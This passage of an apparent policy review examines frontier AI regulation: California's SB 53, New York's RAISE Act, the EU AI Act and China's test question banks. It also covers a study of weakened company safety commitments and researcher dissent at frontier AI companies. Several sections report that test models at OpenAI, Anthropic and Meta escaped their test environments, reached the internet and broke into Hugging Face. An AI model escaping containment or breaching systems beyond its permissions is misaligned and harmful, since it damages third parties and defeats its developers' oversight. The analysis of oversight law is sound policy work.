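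Companies hired more responsible-AI specialists, and performance targets now reward some of the work. But several studies in the review found that engineers who could choose their projects often preferred ones with more money and staff. The specialists who stayed reported burnout. Bias auditing does not yet offer much of a career in which to gain prestige.

The clearest changes in the work were ones that developers wanted anyway, such as the start-up's new logs. Employees say their companies also test for bias earlier than they used to. In New York, the law led to some reports, and one employer decided because of it not to use its software for local jobs. But Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law had reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to see. The city has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (New York City Council,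 *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

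## Frontier companies' safety documents under Californian, European and Chinese law

American and European laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have each company write its own rules for severe risks in a safety framework, and require it to publish and follow them. This leaves much more to the company than New York City's bias audit law, which specifies the calculation that auditors must perform.

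The leading companies were already publishing frameworks before the law, so the idea didn't come from it, but the law might have made their promises more reliable.

### From pledge to statute

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the policy set out capability levels and the safety measures each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those measures in place in time. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

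Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Nobody could fine them for missing the date, but Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI all published their first frameworks between 3 and 17 February 2025, according to the dates in *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026). A deadline and an audience of rivals evidently had some effect, as they did on the chief executives at INPO's annual conference. But six of the original sixteen, including Samsung and Mistral AI, are not on *Silent Revision*'s list of the twelve developers that have published a framework.

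Fear of legislation may have helped too. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and that summer California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. After the veto, a working group that Newsom had asked for advice recommended whistleblower protections and rules in line with leading safety practices, which were largely what the best-known companies were already doing. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law that California eventually passed as a pared-down successor to SB 1047. GovAI calls the voluntary frameworks a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

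This is ratification, at least in outline. It is also close to legal endogeneity, because the regulated companies supplied the model for the regulation.

### What the laws require

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies, explains that the act covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The stricter duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

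A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties and protects its models' weights from theft. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law, and penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

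New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but allows only 72 hours for incident reports and requires more detailed frameworks. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws. The legislators added a requirement for annual independent audits of companies' safety practices, as Edinger (2026) describes in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*.

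The audits address the most obvious weakness of California's law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, but Newsom made a similar criticism, saying the law "does a little, not enough."

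The EU's AI Act applies to more companies because its threshold is 10²⁵ training operations for models deployed in Europe. Its general duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Companies could easily come to treat a Californian fine as a price, as parents did with the daycare late fee in Haifa, unless the bad publicity costs them more.

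A code of practice explains how companies can comply with the AI Act, and it covers safety work in much more detail than SB 53 does. For example, it recommends that testers get at least twenty business days with a model before release, including access to versions with few safeguards. Most new frontier models also need testing by qualified outsiders, and the company's risk staff must be independent and have adequate resources.

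OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the safety chapter of the code, but Meta declined. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does. According to the Commission's guidelines, companies in this position may receive more requests for information.

Supporters of the American laws think it would be a mistake to fix detailed tests now. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design the precautions and tries to verify what they report. This is sensible if the state does verify the reports, but so far California has relied much more on trust.

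### One document for the law, another for the company

Companies could have made their existing frameworks comply with the new laws. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a second document instead.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It said this document would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what Anthropic thought best practice should be. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In an accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and said the new document focused on specific regulatory obligations.

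There are good reasons for this. OpenAI's legal document defines severe harm to include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for much worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence. Managing both kinds of risk with one set of thresholds would be awkward. Anthropic also wrote that it wanted the policy to focus on its most important measures rather than cover every legal duty.

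Keeping the SB 53 framework separate from the voluntary policy is also convenient for the companies' lawyers. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so every precise promise in it adds legal risk. A cautious lawyer would recommend vague wording in the framework and leave the ambitious numbers in the voluntary policy.

OpenAI's legal document appears to follow this advice. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements" and promises in it to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Safety managers can propose changes, but the legal department oversees the process and works out which updates are necessary.

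One argument for the arrangement is that companies will promise more if a promise can't get them fined. Short and Toffel's finding about explicit threats gives this some support. But they also found that close surveillance helped, and nobody inspects AI companies to check that they follow their voluntary policies.

Anthropic's legal document has also followed its voluntary one. On 8 July 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, and on 24 July it changed the compliance framework's threshold for models that can automate AI research to match. The rule that California can enforce therefore changed because Anthropic had changed its own policy, as Edelman would expect.

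Publishing a framework has become fairly easy. The research group METR (2025) offers a public template, based mainly on the EU's code, with sample wording and blanks to fill in. The template helps companies new to the subject, but it also makes a published framework weak evidence that a company has thought about the risks.

### Risk tiers that nobody published

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports the allegation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

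The accusation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework. It sets out tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It also names harmful manipulation as a fourth category. But OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

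OpenAI had tested these models under its Preparedness Framework and given Astra the framework's highest rating for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project pointed out that the framework has no assessment for loss of control. The omission was awkward because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said it published its findings in its safety frameworks and in the reports that accompany new models, and repeated that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that SB 53 lets companies choose whatever rules they like but then requires them to follow those rules.

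Johnston is right about the principle, but the case against OpenAI is less clear. In its framework, OpenAI promises to review the tiers when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and to document the results, but it doesn't plainly promise to publish a tier for every model. It also describes most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory, and its lawyers could cite the phrase "where appropriate and practicable". If that defence works, a company can largely escape the most distinctive part of SB 53 by drafting its framework carefully. If it fails, OpenAI would face a maximum penalty of $3 million for three violations.

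Whatever the legal answer, the episode suggests that the older framework still guided OpenAI's public safety reports. The document written for regulators described a way of classifying risks that did not appear in the reports for three later releases.

### Anthropic's claim about quiet abandonment

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improved or competition grew. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety commitment about two months later.

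On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the general promise to pause if safety measures fell behind. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while less careful rivals continued, the rivals would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. It still promised to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it had a clear lead, and it added regular public reports on risk.

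The argument is reasonable, but the original promise was supposed to withstand competition. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

Anthropic's public account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words, by Zhu's count. That openness can't be attributed to SB 53, because the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. SB 53 makes it hard for a large developer to stop publishing a framework, but the developer can still weaken one if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days.

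### 710 commitments

Zhu's study is the best evidence of how often, and how openly, companies change their promises. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks he or she could find and compared the commitments in twelve revisions by seven companies, producing 710 entries. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, how strongly it bound the company, or what would happen after a bad test result. For the eight revisions that came with some explanation from the company, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the explanation would learn about each change.

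Companies had made 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% of which weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks were not simply shrinking. With these additions included, just under half of all material changes were weakenings, removals or moves.

The companies' explanations did not clearly identify 64% of material changes. They mentioned the general subject of 34% without making clear what had changed, and left out the other 30% altogether. They omitted or were vague about 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. This difference almost disappears if a vague mention counts as disclosure.

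The table leaves out three revisions that xAI made in 2025, all without any explanation that Zhu could find.

| Revised framework | Date | Material changes | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or moved them | Changes not clearly disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 82% | 56% |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 94% | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 74% | 75% |
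| Microsoft | February 2026 | 21 | 69% | 86% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 93% | 67% |
| Meta 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 46% | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 38% | 48% |
| xAI | June 2026 | 44 | 71% | No explanation found |
| Naver 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 73% | 71% |

Anthropic's first framework contained a broad commitment to pause if its models outpaced its safety procedures. The October 2024 version replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" in the corresponding situation, and Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's explanation. The commitment had therefore begun to weaken more than a year before SB 53 took effect.

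OpenAI had committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. Its 2025 revision kept only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this among the twelve items in its list of changes. Meta made a bigger change and disclosed it in its own list. It used to promise not to release a model with a "high" risk rating, but now allows release if its safeguards bring the risk down.

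### Before and after the legal duties

The share of unclear changes rose from 60% in the three revisions before 1 January 2026 to 67% in the five after it. It should have fallen if SB 53 had made companies more open about their revisions. Weakenings fell slightly, from 78% to 72% of changes to existing commitments.

This is a poor test of the law, though, because there are too few revisions to support a causal claim, as Zhu acknowledges. Some revisions were also put in the wrong group. Google had signed the EU's code, and signatories were expected to comply from August 2025, so its September revision wasn't entirely free of legal duties. Anthropic's version 3.0 came after SB 53 took effect but changed the policy that Anthropic calls voluntary. Naver is a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover.

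xAI's June 2026 revision is probably a better test. xAI published the previous version two days before SB 53 took effect and gave it a title very close to the law's own term for these documents. That version included a numerical limit: xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The revised version replaced this with a general promise to apply criteria for acceptable risk. Zhu found no explanation of this or any other change. xAI may have published a justification somewhere that Zhu didn't find, but if it didn't, it is hard to see how it met the thirty-day requirement.

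Even Anthropic's compliance framework is difficult to check. Its list of changes shows that Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four categories in March 2026, but doesn't show whether they became stricter. When Zhu looked for the framework's three earlier versions, they were no longer on the site that had hosted them, so an outsider couldn't compare the documents.

In one case the law seems to have lowered a company's standard. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, "to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's code requires an assessment at least once a year, so Microsoft went from exceeding the requirement to meeting the minimum, as people who worry about crowding out would predict. This is only one commitment, and the twice-yearly discussions may not have achieved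 much.

Zhu's figures depend heavily on judgement, much of it from Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Claude helped with the first round of coding, then Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. Other runs of Claude did most of the later checking, and no second person coded the documents independently. Claude therefore helped to grade Anthropic's own revisions, which is a little awkward, but there is no sign that it was lenient.

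After Zhu re-examined the entries the coders disagreed on, the share of changes that companies hadn't mentioned at all fell from 53% to 30%. The broader figure for unclear disclosure fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is more dependable. Neither figure distinguishes a trivial weakening from a dangerous one, and a company might drop a commitment because it had found a better precaution.

Zhu proposes that the law should require companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens their commitments. This would take little work, and Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its voluntary policy, though not of version 3.0, the largest revision. The requirement would make it much harder for a company to abandon its promises quietly, although it could still do so in public.

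### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law.

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. None of these incidents triggered SB 53's reporting rules, which mostly cover incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in that physically harmed nobody could easily fall outside them.

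OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, which describes the Hugging Face attack almost exactly. A law written around that attack may miss other kinds of accident, although OpenAI also asked for better protection against models that bypass a developer's own controls.

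The timing suggests that self-interest may have contributed to this, along with any emerging norm that led OpenAI to value a rule it had resisted. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a proposal that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, weeks before the attack, to build a federal law on the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. A large company might prefer one national rule to several state ones, and would certainly prefer its competitors to have the same duties. After the attack, OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation.

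The attack probably explains the specific changes that OpenAI requested, and SB 53 was an existing law that could be amended to include them. In November the state sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### Question banks in China

By contrast, China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online content, runs the system.

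A technical standard from February 2024 describes the tests in detail and lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. A national standard with similar tests followed in November 2025.

A company has to prepare three sets of questions under the 2024 standard:

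- **General test questions.** The company needs at least 2,000, covering all 31 risks. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample must be acceptable.
- **Questions the model should refuse.** There must be at least 500, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those sampled.
- **Questions the model should answer.** There must again be at least 500, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5% of those sampled.

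The last set prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. A chatbot fails if it refuses to discuss the Chinese constitution or discusses it in the wrong way.

Violations of these rules are much easier to identify than violations of a promise to assess risks "where appropriate". A model that refuses 94% of the prohibited questions fails. Under Lane and colleagues' theory, such a clear line should have a stronger effect on norms. But only the company and the regulator know whether a model has passed, because the public doesn't see the results.

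Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that, according to an employee, one AI start-up failed the first time without a clear reason. Learning how to satisfy the regulator became part of the staff's job. They asked peers at other firms what to change and passed on the second attempt, after months of work.

Chinese developers therefore had to test mainly for risks from the content of a model's answers. Under the 2024 standard, companies should also pay attention to longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help make biological or chemical weapons. But the standard sets no questions or pass rates for these dangers, so a company could pass without testing for them. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, yet none of Zhu's twelve companies is Chinese. Some Chinese researchers do study catastrophic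 risks, and a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai helped publish a framework for managing them in 2025, although no filing requirement obliged them to do this work.

American companies' interest in catastrophic risk also predates American law on the subject, so it would be unfair to credit the law for it. But the comparison suggests that when a regulator specifies the tests, companies become good at those tests, whether or not the tests cover the worst dangers.

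### The four questions

Leading Western developers came to expect each other to publish safety frameworks before the law required it. The best evidence is the rush to publish before the Paris summit, though some signatories never published one. The companies did not similarly agree on what a framework should contain or how strictly to follow it. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the loudest criticism came from outside observers. SB 53 probably made frameworks more permanent, but there is little evidence that it made developers think worse of a rival that weakens its own. In China, the filing system has never lapsed, so it is hard to tell which tests companies would continue without it.

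California's attorney general can seek fines, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve a release. The EU's code gives outside evaluators access to models but no veto. At OpenAI, lawyers gained control over changes to the legal framework document, but not over the model. Chinese officials have the most direct power, since a company can't lawfully launch a public chatbot until they are satisfied. Because that power belongs to a regulator, it did little to raise the standing of safety staff inside the companies.

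There is little evidence on prestige, but knowing about frontier AI law does seem to have become useful for a career. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to the California office that receives incident reports. Three job changes are too few to establish a trend, and companies may seek out policy experts while their engineers still give those experts little attention.

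Companies' safety documents changed far more visibly than their work. Companies wrote second frameworks, lists of changes and justifications, and OpenAI described tiers that it then left out of its reports on new models. Zhu's study measures promises, so it can't show whether testing got better or worse. The EU's code could affect testing more directly, since it covers how long evaluators have with a model and what they can see, but the Commission has only been able to enforce it since August 2026. The clearest change to products was in China, where companies had to change how their models answered questions before releasing them.

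## Researchers and safety staff inside frontier AI companies

In most of the earlier cases, practitioners reacted to a regulator's actions. At frontier AI companies, admired researchers have also pressed their employers to accept more regulation, sometimes successfully.

### Why executives listen

In the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies. They have influence mainly because very few people know how to improve the most capable models. In 2025, companies competing for the best of these people offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

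Top researchers also get favourable terms on when they receive their shares. They can say more or less what they like on X, where they announce results, criticise rivals and argue about the dangers of AI. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

None of this prestige comes from law. It fits the second of two theories Sandefur tested on lawyers, that people are respected for working close to the profession's technical core. Curi's pay figures don't separate safety researchers from everyone else, so they can't show whether safety work pays as well as making models more capable.

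Researchers' leverage doesn't always favour caution. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid". The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had led the push, according to Fortune (2024). Employees then used their leverage to get Altman back. They signed a letter threatening to follow him to a new research team at Microsoft, as Fortune (2023) reported, and he was in charge again within days. Six months later Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI with Sutskever, resigned and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

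### A petition that the bosses signed too

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that if AI systems do AI research by themselves, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

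The signatories wanted governments and companies to have the means to slow down if they later decided to, but did not ask for a pause. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, contrasts the statement with the 2023 call for a pause led by Elon Musk, which came from outside the leading companies and never took effect.

This petition was not entirely grassroots. Its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it from their official accounts. Huxiu also reports that some academics and people in the industry suspect leading companies wanted regulators to change the rules because they were losing ground. A chief executive who would like to slow down, but only if rivals do too, has an obvious reason to welcome a government that can force those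 rivals to slow down.

John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. His comment is close to Cooter's account of how a law changes norms. In Cooter's example, a statute shows engineers that their colleagues also want more testing. Here the researchers learned one another's views from a list of names, before any statute on the subject existed.

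Meta's chief scientist was among those who signed, but Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, published his objections the same day. He argued that preaching AI doom and centralising control was more dangerous.

### A resignation that colleagues endorsed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Coxon was not one of the companies' safety staff. He had spent three years at the two companies on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model.

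In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate under the competitive pressure they faced, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

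Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence. Amodei replied that he mostly agreed with Coxon, then set out how Anthropic would continue its work (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

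When Coxon publicly accused Anthropic of endangering everyone, a senior colleague and the chief executive said that he was largely right. In many industries, former colleagues would at best have stayed silent. Their response is good evidence that researchers at Anthropic accept open criticism as legitimate. But Anthropic gave up little by agreeing with Coxon, because it continued to develop its models.

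Speaking out cost Coxon his stock options. In *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Kanchwala reports that Coxon left two months before he would have received them. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry, so he wasn't using the publicity to find a better job in it.

By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation from OpenAI two years earlier, even though Leike was much more senior and an expert on the subject. This may be because a warning is more convincing from someone who builds the models than from someone who works on their safety. More likely, it is because Coxon resigned weeks after AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers, when far more people were paying attention.

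### OpenAI changes its position

Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers in several states. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. In September 2026 it also supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for outsiders to assess AI developers' work.

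Employees also influenced the personal political donations of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Some of OpenAI's researchers openly criticised the group, and Brockman dropped plans to give it another $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor report based on internal messages, credits employees with the change. It also says that OpenAI's chief strategy officer previewed a blog post on AI policy for staff in June, which suggests that executives cared how they would react.

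A strong rival explanation is that executives were responding to a series of safety incidents and growing public hostility to AI. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to make the rules as favourable as possible. OpenAI's spokesperson said the most important factor was what the company was seeing in its own technology and how fast that technology was advancing.

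| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | OpenAI proposes a federal law based on the state laws |
| 6 July | Illinois' governor signs SB 315 |
| Late July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face, and the petition appears about a week later |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 15 September | CBS News reports OpenAI's support for parts of the FRONTIER Act |
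| 29 September | Companies sign the White House accord |
| 30 September | The *New York Times* reports that Brockman has dropped the donation |
| 1 October | OpenAI confirms that it has dismissed three researchers |

The Hugging Face attack can't explain OpenAI's proposal in June, or its support for the Illinois bill if that bill was SB 315. Employees could have influenced both decisions, but so could the wish for a single national rule. The request to strengthen SB 53 looks much more like a response to the attack. Constantin reports that the attack also led OpenAI to rewrite its own safety rules.

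Brockman's case offers the best evidence for employee pressure. The money was his own, no new bill required him to keep it, and his colleagues had objected publicly. But Yildirim describes an "intense backlash" that extended beyond OpenAI's staff.

Admired researchers don't always prevail. Meta disclosed an escape by its own models soon after OpenAI's, and its chief scientist signed the petition, but its chief executive still rejected the approach. The effects of incidents and employee pressure can't be fully separated, since the petition followed the attack by about a week. The attack probably gave researchers an argument that executives found hard to dismiss, and the researchers kept raising it with them.

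Some people in Washington did not welcome the change. Policymakers complained to Curi that AI companies opposed proposals at some points and supported them at others. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Researchers had also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon earlier in the year. A government agreement with one of these companies may now need the support of the company's scientists as well as its chief executive.

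### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes a letter about the dismissals that the researchers published to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. After the letter appeared, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, which it called a "breach of trust", and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

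Each of the researchers gave a different account:

- Korbak was a point of contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said OpenAI had told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared.
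- Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), gives the critics' reading. On 12 September, Altman called giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have "a great idea". OpenAI then signed the White House accord, which promises outside evaluation, and two days later dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. Koch, Turner and Scorah conclude that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. They help AI whistleblowers, so they came to the case with a view, but the sequence of events does look bad.

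OpenAI's explanation could be true. A company whose models and methods are worth stealing needs staff to follow confidentiality rules, and it may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more confidential information. It also didn't dismiss people simply for expressing alarm, since its chief scientist and chief research officer had both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But until OpenAI explains what the three did wrong, its other employees can only guess what could get them dismissed. The researchers said the dismissals had already made people feel less free to disagree about safety.

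Outside auditors depend on employees to tell them which tests failed and which records to ask for, and a careful employee may now decide to say as little as possible. INPO had a similar problem with nuclear plants, and its chief executive thought staff became more candid once the full report went only to their own utility.

### What the law offers dissenters

Before SB 53, an employee who wanted to warn the public had very little legal protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained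 that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, when most of the dangers that worried them broke no law.

SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Korbak's job probably qualified, but Coxon, the best-known dissenter of 2026, worked on pre-training and probably wasn't covered, so he would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers employees in every industry, but according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it leaves out contractors and protects only reports of illegal conduct.

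Early drafts of SB 53 had broader protections, covering any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) in the San Francisco Public Press. Removing contractors mattered a lot because they often outnumber employees in the AI industry. An analysis of the final bill for the California Legislature lists that removal alongside a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Late changes also removed third-party audits, which OpenAI came to support a year later.

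The remaining protection covers only catastrophic dangers, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee.

Lawyers also disagree about what a dissenter could win. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to employers, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), says covered employees can seek damages, a court order and legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the act doesn't provide compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts long, expensive litigation over the remedies it does provide. An employee with millions of dollars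 in unvested shares would want a clearer answer before speaking up.

SB 53 also protects reports only when they are made to public authorities or to people inside the company with power to act. It therefore largely fails to protect the two ways in which researchers had the most effect in 2026, which were talking to independent evaluators such as METR and talking to the public, as Coxon did on X.

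In November 2025, the European Commission opened a channel for anonymous reports of suspected AI Act violations. The Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to such reports. The directive covers contractors and board members as well as employees. But it protects people who report breaches of law, so it may not help someone worried about a dangerous but lawful project.

Congress has considered going further. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. The same standard has protected government employees for decades. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would give nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors.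 The Great American AI Act, a broad draft law on AI, also contains whistleblower provisions.

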